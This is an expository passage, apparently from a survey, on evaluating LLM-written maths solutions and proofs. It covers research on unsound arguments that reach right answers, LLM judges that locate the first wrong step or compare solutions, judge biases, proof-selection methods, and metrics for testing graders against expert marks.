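(The paper's introduction puts the share of flawed OpenMathReasoning solutions at 57.7%, which seems to be a slip. In its detailed results, 57.7% is the share of right answers with sound reasoning.)

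The students also recorded the main error in each flawed solution. Logical fallacies made up 59.8% of these errors and guesses 34.1%, which leaves about 6% for circular arguments, mishandled inequalities and miscalculations combined. So even a perfect step checker would have found the main error in at most one flawed solution in sixteen.

The gap between right answers and correct solutions was wider on harder problems. In *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) had seven evaluators with olympiad or research backgrounds mark five models' solutions to 455 problems from IMO shortlists. On the problems with a final answer, the models' answers were right between 30.8% and 63.2% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 had the most right answers, but none of them came with a fully correct solution. o3-mini had the highest share of right answers with fully correct solutions, at 14.3%.

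When a problem had a final answer, models more often made the mistake of trying a few values or generalising from examples, whereas on problems that asked only for a proof, they more often invented a theorem or asserted a step without justifying it. This makes sense, since testing small cases is a good way to guess an answer but doesn't produce a proof. The same models were also poor at judging whether a solution was correct. For example, o1 accepted 31% of the correct solutions and 39% of the flawed ones.

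In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which require full proofs. Two former national-level competitors marked the solutions to each problem. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, with 12.6 out of 42, and seven models scored 2.0 or less. The markers recorded the first error in each solution, which was usually a logical one. The algebra and arithmetic were generally strong.

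The model QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfied the condition in Problem 5, then put only 2 in the answer box. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a single boxed answer.

They also tried to automate the marking by giving three models the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a marked script. o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 out of 42, while people had given them 0.9. Claude 3.7's marks were similarly inflated. The third judge, o4-mini, was much closer to the human marks on some solutions, giving the May version of DeepSeek-R1 12.0, but it gave o1-pro 12.8 where people had given 1.2. Language models could read the sentences that a step checker ignores, but in early 2025 they often gave credit for bad ones.

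### How far the gap has closed

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, which uses a program to check proofs in simple formal logic, reports rapid progress on its basic tasks. But even the best models often wrote an invalid inference in a proof and then rejected the same inference when they saw it by itself. This is a reason to have a model check steps separately, even if it wrote them.

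The newest figures are from *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), which collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to hard physics questions with exact answers. Of these solutions, 154 reached the right answer, and 24 of the 154 contained a false step. In 22 of the 24, the mistake didn't matter much because the model had repaired or abandoned it, it concerned a side remark, or the answer came out the same.

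Only two right answers rested on an argument that had really failed. One was a count of the eigenvalues in a certain set that lie below 14. The model treated two of them as equal, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85. The count was still right because both are below 14.

Two out of 154 is 1.3%, whereas about half of the right answers in *Right Is Not Enough* had unsound arguments. The difference is due partly to progress and partly to how errors were defined, since Yeadon and colleagues did not count omitted proofs or plausible but unsupported claims as errors. The symmetry solution might well pass under their rules, because the minimum is at a = b = 1. The result is therefore good evidence that strong models now rarely reach the right answer to a long calculation by luck. It is weaker evidence that they justify general claims, which is most of what an olympiad marker looks for.

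### Asking a model for the first wrong step

An LLM judge can read arguments that a program can't. A common approach is to number the steps and ask the judge to name the first wrong one, or to say there is none. A person can then go straight to that step, which is more useful than a mark alone. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) describes the possible errors. The judge may pass a wrong solution, fail a correct one, or correctly reject a solution but name the wrong step.

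*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematical experts marked all 1,860 steps, which took more than 500 hours.

Their score, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of how often the judge accepts a correct solution and how often it finds the first error in a flawed one, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. The researchers either asked the judge directly for the first error or asked it for a verdict on every step and took the first step it marked wrong.

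| Judge | Asked for the first error | Asked about every step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 45.2 | 33.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.3 | 38.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.5 | 7.3 |

Llama scored 2.5, although the plain average of its two rates was 49.4%. Together, these figures imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct solutions and located about 1% of the errors. It had scored 58.0 on ProcessBench, an older test with easier problems and weaker solvers. Asking about every step helped GPT-5 and Gemini, perhaps because it made them check each one more closely, but it hurt several weaker models.

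The undetected errors are the kind that calculation does not catch. Seed-OSS-36B accepted a step in one solution where Gemini claimed an identity between polynomials but had shown it at only a single point. In another solution, it accepted a step where Claude split a proof into cases and left one out.

Newer judges do better. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a set of 350 olympiad problems in algebra and number theory, each with a proof. It correctly identified the faulty step or reported "no error" on 72.3% of them. With the evidence from SymPy and Lean, this rose to 81.4%, or 32 more proofs. On 200 university-level problems, the same evidence raised its accuracy from 75.0% to 84.5%. Formal checking of small steps helped on both sets, but almost one in five verdicts on the olympiad set was still wrong.

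In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) get some of the same benefit without a formal language. A model rewrites the proof as short blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, then checks each block separately. In a solution to Problem 6 of the 2024 IMO, one lemma showed that a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma cited this as if it showed that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} is a counterexample, and the model caught the error once the premises were written out next to the argument.

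GPT-5.4 mini checked the *Hard2Verify* solutions eight times, and a step was counted as wrong if any run flagged it. An ordinary judge and the block method both found around 90% of the wrong steps, and the block method raised fewer false alarms. A single run would find fewer wrong steps, because these results pool all eight.

Yeadon and colleagues found that their eight judges named the first false step in an average of only 26% of the flawed physics solutions. This figure isn't comparable with the 72.3% for GPT-5.4, which includes credit for accepting correct proofs, and the average includes some weak models. One of these, DeepSeek V4 Flash, caught 97% of the flawed solutions by objecting to 94.5% of all solutions. The best judge, Fable 5, detected an error in 73% of the flawed solutions and wrongly objected to 4% of the correct ones.

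The first error in a solution is also not always well defined. In a pilot where six people marked the same solutions, pairs of them agreed on the exact step only 43% of the time, and agreed to within one step 64% of the time. If step 4 makes a vague claim and step 5 uses it wrongly, either could reasonably be called the first error. For most purposes, it is good enough for a judge to identify an adjacent step.

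Giving the judges the reference answer raised their average balanced accuracy, which weights flawed and clean solutions equally, from 0.637 to 0.796. But a program that only compared final answers would have scored 0.888. With the reference answer, the judges caught more errors in solutions with wrong answers, but there was no evidence that they caught more in solutions with right answers.

A further experiment shows that a judge's verdict depends strongly on what it is told about the answer. The researchers took solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the judges that those answers were correct. In 177 cases, a judge had found the exact error when it saw no reference answer, but in 98 of these it now passed the solution. When the researchers instead attached a wrong reference answer to an error-free solution, the judges objected much more often, and 83% of the new objections were to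 a step inside the argument, even though the steps were all sound.

Sixteen of the 99 questions the researchers examined closely had a wrong reference answer, which is too many to ignore. It is therefore better to compare the answers separately and have the judge look for the first error without seeing the reference answer.

Telling a judge what to look for helps. In *Right Is Not Enough*, a list of error types improved QwQ-32B's detection of flawed solutions more than splitting the solution into steps did, and using both worked best. The list also helped most of the other judges more than splitting did, but not o1-mini. The prompts in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) list several of the faults from the table above, including missing cases, false equivalences and theorems applied without checking their conditions. They also include proving something other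 than what the question asked, which is easy to miss when every step is correct.

### When a solution needs adjudication

A solution needs adjudication if its conclusion depends on anything a program hasn't tested. One way to check is to cross out the text between the calculations and see whether the conclusion still follows from the calculations alone.

A program can prove that n² + n + 41 is prime for n from 0 to 39 by checking all forty values, but those values don't prove that the expression is always prime. Similarly, if a solution uses "by symmetry" to place the minimum of a² + b² at a = b = 1, checking that 1² + 1² = 2 doesn't verify the appeal to symmetry. Phrases such as "for all", "the only solutions are", "it suffices to show" and "without loss of generality" also introduce claims that need a reason, which is usually not an equation.

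A program can sometimes settle such a claim by a different method from the solver's. For example, it can solve a low-degree polynomial equation and show that the list of roots is complete. That confirms the answer, but if the task was to prove it, the marker still has to judge the solver's own argument.

Rejecting a solution takes less work. A counterexample such as n = 40 disproves a general claim, so no judge has to read the rest of the solution. A failed equation is weaker evidence, so before rejecting the solution, the judge should check that the equation is false under the problem's conditions and that a later step relies on it.

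## Asking a model which solution is right

A marker can ask an LLM judge which of two solutions is right, whether a single solution is right, or how many marks a solution earns.

Suppose a judge compares the symmetry solution with the valid proof that a² + b² is at least 2 when a + b = 2. It can notice that only the valid proof rules out all other pairs. A judge that sees the symmetry solution alone has to spot the missing reason without that comparison. But if both candidates rely on symmetry, a judge that must choose will still pick one, and its choice won't show that neither argument proves the claim. A pass/fail question lets it reject both. Marks allow that too, and they can also distinguish between two flawed attempts if the judge applies the scale consistently.

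The methods also differ in how many calls they need. For eight candidates, giving each a verdict or mark takes eight calls. A knockout tournament takes seven comparisons, since each one removes a candidate, and comparing every pair takes 28. A judge's choice can depend on which solution it reads first, so each comparison is usually run in both orders, which doubles the number of calls.

### Eight judges and 36 pairs of solvers

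In a study posted in 2024 and published in 2025, Stephan and colleagues tested a version of the comparison question on eight open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model served as both solver and judge. Pairing each model with every other model, and with a second attempt of its own, gave 36 pairs of solvers.

The problems came from three datasets: 1,319 school word problems (GSM8K), 254 multiple-choice questions (AQUA-RAT) and 1,516 competition problems from the two hardest levels of MATH. The judge received the question and both solutions, without a reference answer, and chose one of four verdicts: both right, both wrong, only the first right, or only the second right. Stephan and colleagues gave every judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

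Llama 3.1 70B was the best judge overall. The table gives the percentage of its verdicts that were correct.

| Pairs of solutions | GSM8K | AQUA-RAT | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 90.1 | 74.5 | 61.2 |
| Same final answer | 95.3 | 79.8 | 79.1 |
| Different final answers | 70.0 | 57.4 | 49.0 |
| Exactly one right | 78.2 | 66.4 | 71.9 |

Much of the 90% score on GSM8K comes from easy cases. The figures imply that the two solvers gave the same answer in roughly three quarters of the GSM8K pairs, and on school problems a shared answer is usually right. When both solutions were right, the best judges marked them both right more than 95% of the time. A program that output "both right" whenever the answers matched would also do well on these pairs, without checking any of the reasoning. On MATH, the solvers gave the same answer in only about 40% of pairs.

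Judges did worst when both solutions were wrong. This explains why Llama scored 71.9% on MATH pairs with exactly one right solution but only 49.0% on all pairs with different answers, which include pairs where both answers are wrong. Such pairs must have been common, because the eight models solved only 43% of the MATH problems on average. Yet across the three datasets, Llama judged both solutions wrong only 8.4% of the time, and Qwen 2.5 72B only 5.6%.

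The bottom row matters most for choosing between solutions, and larger models didn't always score higher there. Qwen 2.5 14B scored 79.6% on the MATH pairs with exactly one right solution, ahead of Llama and the 72B Qwen model. Gemma 2 2B scored 22.6%, slightly worse than picking one of the four verdicts at random. All these figures come from one short prompt, so a better prompt might have raised them.

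### The pull towards the stronger model

When exactly one solution was right, a judge's accuracy depended heavily on which model had written it. On MATH problems that Qwen 2.5 14B got right and Gemma 2 2B got wrong, Llama 3.1 70B judged correctly 94.6% of the time. On those that Gemma 2 2B got right and Llama itself got wrong, it judged correctly only 14.5% of the time, though that figure comes from just 62 verdicts. Across all pairs, the difference between the two solvers' overall scores accounted for more than 78% of the variation in a judge's accuracy.

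Stephan and colleagues conclude that judges are biased towards stronger models, and suspect that these models write more convincingly. That may be right, but two other explanations fit the same numbers.

First, the judge may make the same mistake as the strong solver. Problems that a strong model gets wrong are often hard for the judge too, and in the 14.5% case the wrong solution came from the judge model itself. Second, a weak model's right answer may be lucky. Gemma 2 2B scored 27% on AQUA-RAT, where guessing among five options would give 20%. A judge that read its arguments carefully would have good reason to reject many of its right answers, but each rejection would count as an error because the study's scoring is based on the final answer.

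The pull also helps on average. Llama solved 47.1% of the MATH problems and Gemma 2 2B solved 7.1%. These scores and the 62 verdicts imply that, of the problems only one of the two models solved, Llama solved about 95%. A judge that always sided with Llama would therefore be right on about 95% of those problems without reading anything.

### Predicting verdicts from the wording

To test whether judges respond to style, Stephan and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict each judge's verdict without doing any mathematics. Some classifiers used the words in the two solutions, while others used only sequences of 5 to 13 parts of speech, such as noun, verb and adjective, ignoring what the words meant. Both types correctly predicted roughly 70–75% of the four largest judges' verdicts.

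This result is less impressive than it sounds, because Llama's verdict was "both right" 51.8% of the time. Always guessing "both right" would therefore predict about half of its verdicts. The words also reveal the topic and therefore the difficulty, so a classifier that recognises an easy school problem can guess "both right" regardless of how the judge reached that verdict.

A deeper problem is that wording correlates with correctness. If stronger models have a recognisable style, then even a judge that checked every step would give verdicts that a style classifier could partly predict. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, show how strong this effect can be with human verdicts. (This is a different Mahdavi from the first author of *Brains vs. Bytes*.)

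A deliberately silly rule for judging the test proofs from *The Open Proof Corpus* rejected every proof whose problem mentioned a triangle, accepted the remaining proofs that contained a row of three hyphens, and rejected everything else. It agreed with the human graders on 65.1% of proofs, compared with 61.4% for GPT-4.1 as a judge. OpenAI's reasoning models happened to separate sections with hyphens and also wrote more correct proofs, while models in general often failed at geometry. The rule's agreement with the graders is therefore not evidence that they were looking for hyphens.

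To test directly whether judges rely on style, one could rewrite a solution in another style while keeping the argument, or break one step while keeping the style, and see whether the verdict changed. Stephan and colleagues did neither, though they say the 25–30% of verdicts they couldn't predict may reflect reasoning or noise. Their result makes it plausible that judges rely on style, but the same result would appear if judges mostly assessed the argument and good arguments had a recognisable style.

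### Ranking models and picking answers

The same judges were very good at identifying the better of two models. Each large judge chose the stronger model's solutions more often in every pair, and the judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters did so in more than 90% of pairs.

The judges did much worse at picking answers. On average, the solutions that Llama 3.1 70B chose were right only 0.3 percentage points more often than those of the better solver in the pair, and for Qwen 2.5 14B the gain was 0.9 points. Stephan and colleagues also had each judge model solve the problem itself and took a majority vote over the three answers. On average, no judge's choices were right more often than this vote.

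An invented example shows how a judge can rank two models correctly but choose poorly between their answers. Out of 100 questions, models A and B both solve 40, A alone solves 30, B alone solves 10, and neither solves 20. Always using A's answer scores 70. Suppose the judge chooses correctly on 90% of the questions that only A solved and on 20% of those that only B solved. It then picks 27 of A's correct answers and 2 of B's, for a total of 40 + 27 + 2 = 69. On the 40 questions that exactly one model solved, it chose A's answer 35 times, so it ranks A above B, which is correct. But it scores one point less than A alone, because a judge can improve on A only by recognising when B alone is right, and this one did so only twice while rejecting 3 of A's correct answers.

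The majority vote makes better use of the judge model by having it solve the problem itself. When A and B disagree, the judge's answer breaks the tie if it matches one of them. A match is good evidence because two wrong answers are less likely to agree than two right ones. The method requires answers that a program can compare, which excludes most proofs, since two valid proofs may have little in common.

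### Judges that can't solve the problem

If the judge's own answer is worth more than its verdict, can a judge mark a problem it can't solve? Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, collected 1,200 responses from six models to 200 questions. Of these, 160 were new questions about business and finance, most of which needed some calculation, and 40 were maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older chatbot benchmark. Three analysts marked each response with access to a reference solution.

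For the comparison test, the researchers built pairs of responses with exactly one correct and asked the judge which was more correct. This is easier than choosing among four verdicts, because "both wrong" is never the right answer. They then separated the questions the judge model had answered correctly itself from those it had answered wrongly. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the human verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

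| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions it answered correctly | Questions it answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| A human-written answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

If the right response appears in each position half the time, a kappa of 0.78 means choosing correctly in about 89% of pairs, and 0.30 means about 65%. GPT-4o was therefore only a little better than chance on the questions it couldn't answer, and seeing its own wrong answer made it worse. Phi-4 scored −0.08 on such questions, no better than chance. This weakness is hard to see in an overall average, because GPT-4o had answered about 70% of the questions correctly.

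GPT-4o's score dropped on the questions it had answered wrongly mostly because it lacked the correct answer. Those questions are also harder, but a human-written reference raised its score on them from 0.30 to 0.83. With a human reference, even Qwen 2.5 7B, a much weaker model, reached 0.63 on the questions it had answered wrongly.

The reference answer has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. GPT-4o's answers worked about as well as human-written ones when people had confirmed that they were correct. A wrong reference led judges to reject correct responses, and could do more harm than an unrelated one. In MT-Bench, 15 of the 40 reference answers were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of the triangle with corners (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0 instead of 3 because of a sign error.

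For these questions, a judge with a reference mostly has to compare answers. A reference helps much less with proofs, where a valid argument by one method doesn't show which step fails in an argument by another. *The Open Proof Corpus* gave eight judges a correct solution alongside each proof, and their accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 points. GPT-5 went from 89.3% to 89.0%.

Solving and judging are still linked for proofs. Three of the four models that judged both their own proofs and others' were least accurate on their own. OpenAI's o3, for example, judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 83.1% of the whole test set. A model that makes an error when writing a proof will often miss it when judging that proof.

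### Weaker judges for stronger solvers

A judge can still be useful for a solver stronger than itself, because choosing correctly in 65% of pairs beats picking at random. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose among eight solutions by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5 mini among eight by GPT-5.2, on problems with a final answer. They tried several questions on the same judges. Two of these questions split quality into five aspects, such as logical soundness, and had the judge assess each one separately.

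| How the final solution was chosen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, AIME | Gemini 3.1 Pro, HMMT | GPT-5.2, AIME | GPT-5.2, HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 96.7 | 50.5 | 66.0 | 26.9 |
| Yes or no on each aspect | 96.7 | 50.5 | 78.0 | 36.6 |
| "Which is better?", asked five times | 95.3 | 49.5 | 69.3 | 31.2 |
| "Which is better?" on each aspect | 98.0 | 54.8 | 82.7 | 39.8 |

The figures are percentages of problems solved, on 150 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and 93 from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the plain comparison still lost to a majority vote, much as it had in 2024. For GPT-5.2, the plain comparison beat the majority vote by a few points, but yes/no questions about particular aspects did better still. So what the judge had to look for mattered at least as much as whether it saw one solution or two.

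One of the paper's HMMT examples shows why combining the two can work. The problem asks for the number of ways to place 1 to 7 around a circle so that neighbouring numbers multiply to at most 20, counting rotations as different. One solution fixes the position of the 7 and finds 8 arrangements. The other multiplies by the seven positions the 7 can take and gets 56, the correct answer. The first solution reads well by itself, but the missing factor of seven is obvious when the two are compared. Four of the five aspect judges preferred the correct solution, and the one checking units had no preference.

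Across all of Guan and Du's tasks, which also included chess and general knowledge, the vote over aspects favored the right solution in 78–92% of pairs where only one was right. But Gemini's gain on HMMT is only four problems, and the tournament takes up to about four times as much input text as yes/no verdicts. Guan and Du also did not separate the problems the judges could solve from those they couldn't, so the result doesn't contradict Krumdick and colleagues.

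### Choosing among proofs

Proofs have no majority answer, so selection depends entirely on the judge. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each problem and then chose one. Without selection, a single proof was correct 26% of the time. The chosen proof was correct 36% of the time when o4-mini gave each proof a verdict or a mark and took one of the best-rated, and 47% of the time when it compared proofs in pairs.

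The tournament with more comparisons beat a simple knockout by only about three points. The methods that judged each proof separately stopped improving after about five proofs, while those that compared proofs kept improving.

Suppose exactly one candidate is valid and the judge always passes it, but also passes each flawed proof with probability 1/5. The marker picks at random among the proofs that pass. With n candidates, the chance of picking the valid one is

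(1 − (4/5)ⁿ) / (n/5),

which is 52% for 8 candidates and 30% for 16. Now suppose that a judge comparing a valid proof with a flawed one prefers the valid one four times in five. In a knockout, the valid proof needs three wins among 8 candidates and four among 16, so it survives with probability (4/5)³ = 51% or (4/5)⁴ = 41%. The two methods start level, but doubling the field adds only one round to the knockout, while it doubles the number of flawed proofs that may pass.

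The calculation assumes independent errors and a single valid proof, though in practice larger pools usually contain more valid proofs. It also gives each proof only one verdict. Judging each proof repeatedly and averaging the verdicts breaks many of the ties, since a proof that passes 31 times out of 32 ranks above one that passes 20 times.

Mahdavi and colleagues did this, and the advantage of comparison largely disappeared. They wanted to reconcile *The Open Proof Corpus* with *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, which had found that marking proofs individually selects better ones than a tournament does. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B chose among 8 proofs for each of 60 problems and 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. They compared a tournament between all pairs of proofs with the average of 32 separate judgements per proof, and repeated the whole experiment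 eight times.

The better method depended on the model and the dataset. Marks from 0 to 7 were not consistently better than pass/fail verdicts at finding a correct proof, but they were better at finding the least bad of several flawed ones. Adding a reference solution or marking scheme didn't help either method, and it made Qwen3-235B worse. Small differences mean little because each of the 29 problems is worth 3.4 percentage points, and only 14 had a correct proof.

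With hundreds of candidates, the number of model calls determines which method is practical. Comparing every pair of 256 proofs takes 32,640 calls, and judging each proof 32 times takes 8,192. Mahdavi and colleagues ran a knockout until 16 proofs remained, which took 240 comparisons, and then judged each survivor 32 times, for 752 calls in all. With GPT-OSS-120B, this combination clearly beat a majority vote on final-answer problems. On Problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which the model could barely solve, it selected a correct proof half the time, whereas the baseline never did. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single problem.

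A tournament produces a winner even when every candidate is flawed, so the winner still needs a pass/fail verdict, which can also be wrong. Mahdavi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs for Problems 5 and 6 of the same olympiad, all written by GPT-OSS-120B, a much weaker model. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven of them. Giving it a reference solution or taking the majority of five verdicts did not fix this. GPT-5 judged 85% of the proofs correctly, but every proof it accepted was wrong, so the researchers want a person to check the result when correct solutions are rare.

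## Setting up a proof grader and testing it against experts

GPT-5 judged 85% of those 48 flawed proofs correctly, but a program that rejected every proof without reading it would have scored 100%. An accuracy figure means little without knowing how many of the proofs were valid. Testing a grader therefore requires several metrics and a set of proofs that experts have marked.

### Agreement on pass or fail

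In an invented example, experts read 100 proofs and find 30 valid. A judge passes 28 of the valid proofs and 14 of the flawed ones.

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 28 | 14 | 42 |
| Judge fails | 2 | 56 | 58 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Pass agreement is the share of proofs on which the judge and the experts give the same verdict, here (28 + 56)/100, or 84%. Precision is the share of passed proofs that are valid, 28/42, or 67%. Recall is the share of valid proofs that the judge passes, 28/30, or 93%. The false-pass rate is the share of invalid proofs that the judge passes, 14/70, or 20%.

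Precision matters more to someone who plans to read only the accepted proofs, because a third of them will be flawed, while recall matters more to a teacher who worries about failing good work.

Cohen's kappa compares the agreement with what chance would produce. If the judge had handed out its 42 passes at random, both sides would pass a proof 0.42 × 0.30 = 12.6% of the time and both would fail it 0.58 × 0.70 = 40.6% of the time, for a chance agreement of 53.2%. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the judge covers:

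κ = (0.84 − 0.532) / (1 − 0.532) = 0.66.

A judge that marks every proof as failing agrees with the experts on 70% of the proofs. The agreement expected by chance is also 70%, so the judge's kappa is 0.

The same judge looks worse on harder problems because fewer of the proofs are valid. Suppose it marks 1,000 proofs, of which only 60 are valid, with the same recall and false-pass rate. It passes 56 valid proofs and 188 flawed ones. Agreement is still 81%, but precision drops to 23% and kappa to 0.30. Precision and kappa therefore don't carry over to a set with a different share of valid proofs. Recall and the false-pass rate might carry over if the new proofs are about as hard to judge.

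This happened when *Autorubric* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on yes/no marking criteria for chemistry answers. On one question the model agreed with the human marker 86.2% of the time, but kappa was only about 0.49 because several of the criteria nearly always had the same verdict.

A known error rate can also correct a biased count. The judge in the example passes 42 of the 100 proofs, when only 30 are valid. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating a judge's error rates on items that people have also labelled, and then adjusting the pass rate it reports on everything else. The standard adjustment is

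true pass rate = (reported pass rate − false-pass rate) / (recall − false-pass rate).

This gives (0.42 − 0.20)/(0.933 − 0.20) = 30% for the first set and (0.244 − 0.20)/0.733 = 6% for the harder one. The second estimate is fragile, because it would fall to about 3% if the false-pass rate were 22% instead of 20%. The paper therefore calls for confidence intervals that include the uncertainty in the judge's own error rates.

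### Agreement on marks

On a scale from 0 to 7, the distance between two marks also matters. The mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between the judge's mark and the expert's. Bias is the average of the judge's mark minus the expert's, so a positive bias means generous marking.

Quadratic weighted kappa penalises a difference by its square, so a mark that is off by 4 costs sixteen times as much as one that is off by 1. Papers usually define it with matrices, but it comes to

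1 − (average squared difference on the same proof) / (average squared difference over all pairings of an expert's mark with a judge's mark).

The denominator serves as the chance baseline. Suppose an expert gives four proofs scores of 0, 0, 1 and 5, and three judges mark them as follows.

| Judge's marks | Mean absolute error | Bias | Correlation | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
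| 2, 2, 3, 7 | 2.0 | +2.0 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 0, 0, 7, 5 | 1.5 | +1.5 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | undefined | 0 |

The judge in the top row scores every proof two marks too high. Its scores correlate perfectly with the expert's, so subtracting 2 would make it an excellent grader. The middle judge scores three proofs correctly but gives full marks to a proof worth 1, and subtracting a constant would not correct all its scores. The bottom judge doesn't read the proofs, yet its mean absolute error equals the middle judge's and is lower than the top judge's.

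*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) concludes that no single measure is reliable by itself when marks are coarse and bunched at a few values. Quadratic weighted kappa, like ordinary kappa, can be low despite close agreement when most proofs get the same mark.

Many papers also report how often the judge comes within one mark of the expert. This measure is easy to understand, but how informative it is depends on the scale. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) points out that a one-mark tolerance is uninformative for a criterion worth one mark or less, since every possible mark falls within the tolerance.

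### How well experts agree

Experts don't agree perfectly with each other, so a grader shouldn't be expected to reach a kappa of 1. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) measured the agreement among three human markers and treated it as a ceiling before comparing the models with the human consensus.

Agreement between experts gives a rough ceiling for how closely a proof grader can match them. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, more than one expert marked 41% of the solutions, and their marks were within one of each other 87.5% of the time. In their study of olympiad grading, Ospanov and colleagues had two experts mark 48 solutions. The two gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one mark 85% of the time, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76. For pass-or-fail grading, Ospanov and colleagues cite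 90.4% agreement between human graders in *The Open Proof Corpus*.

They also use 0.70 as the minimum for an acceptable grader. This threshold comes from guidance on automated scoring in general education, and they note that other fields may need a different one.

A very good judge could agree with the experts' consensus mark more closely than the two experts agreed with each other, so these figures are not a strict ceiling on a judge's score. The experts settle on the consensus mark after discussion, so it should contain fewer slips than either expert's first attempt.

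### ProofBench and ProofGrader

ProofBench, the test set in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, contains 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, including the IMO and the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one proof per problem. Experts with olympiad or Putnam experience marked the 435 proofs from 0 to 7. The mean mark was 2.38 and the median was 1.

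The researchers then gave six models the same proofs with different materials. The table shows the mean absolute error in marks.

| Judge | No materials | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
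| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

With no materials, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o had larger errors than a grader that awarded 0 to everything. That grader's error would equal the experts' mean mark, 2.38.

The marking scheme helped every model more than the reference solution did. Adding the reference solution to the scheme helped only o3 and increased the error for the other five models, although most of these differences are within the margin of uncertainty (±0.1 to 0.2 marks).

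Without materials, o3 was too generous to bad proofs and somewhat harsh on good ones. It overmarked proofs worth 0 to 2 by an average of 1.7 points, and it gave proofs worth 5 to 7 0.8 points less than it did with both materials. It seems to have been poor at judging how much progress a partial argument had made. On one Putnam problem, o3 without materials called a proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7. With both materials, it found that an inequality the proof relied on fails when some of the numbers have absolute value greater than 1, and gave the proof 1.

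The scheme brings a model's marks closer to the experts' partly because the experts used it too. When the researchers replaced it with a new one, o3's error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 or 1.20, depending on which model wrote the replacement. With only a reference solution, the error was 1.33, so a new scheme kept between a third and a half of the original's advantage. The experts could also consult an AI-generated judgement while marking, which may have moved their marks closer to the models'.

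The wording of the instructions mattered less than the choice of model or materials. o3 did best when the instructions let it map alternative methods onto the marking scheme, while Gemini and o4-mini did slightly better under strict instructions. QEDBench, another test of proof judges, found that a stricter marking scheme changed little.

Splitting the work into stages had mixed results and apparently helps a strong model little. In one version, the judge first decided whether the proof was correct and listed its errors, then gave a mark in a second call. This reduced o4-mini's error from 1.37 to 1.25 but raised o3's from 0.96 to 1.07. Asking o3 to criticise its own assessment helped slightly, but adding another call for a final verdict did not help further.

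ProofGrader, the best-performing combination, gives o3 the reference solution, the marking scheme and flexible instructions, runs it five times, and takes the median mark. Its mean absolute error was 0.926, compared with an average of 0.981 for a single run, and it came within one mark of the experts on 77.7% of proofs. Its bias was almost exactly 0, but only because its errors cancelled out. It overmarked 10.8% of the proofs by more than one mark and undermarked 12.2% by more than one.

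An error figure like 0.926 applies only to the set of proofs it was measured on. When two much weaker models wrote the proofs, ProofGrader's error fell to 0.431, because about 70% of those proofs were worth 0 and easy to recognise. Giving every proof in that set a 0 would have produced an error of about 0.85. GPT-4o, even with both materials, had an error of 2.46.

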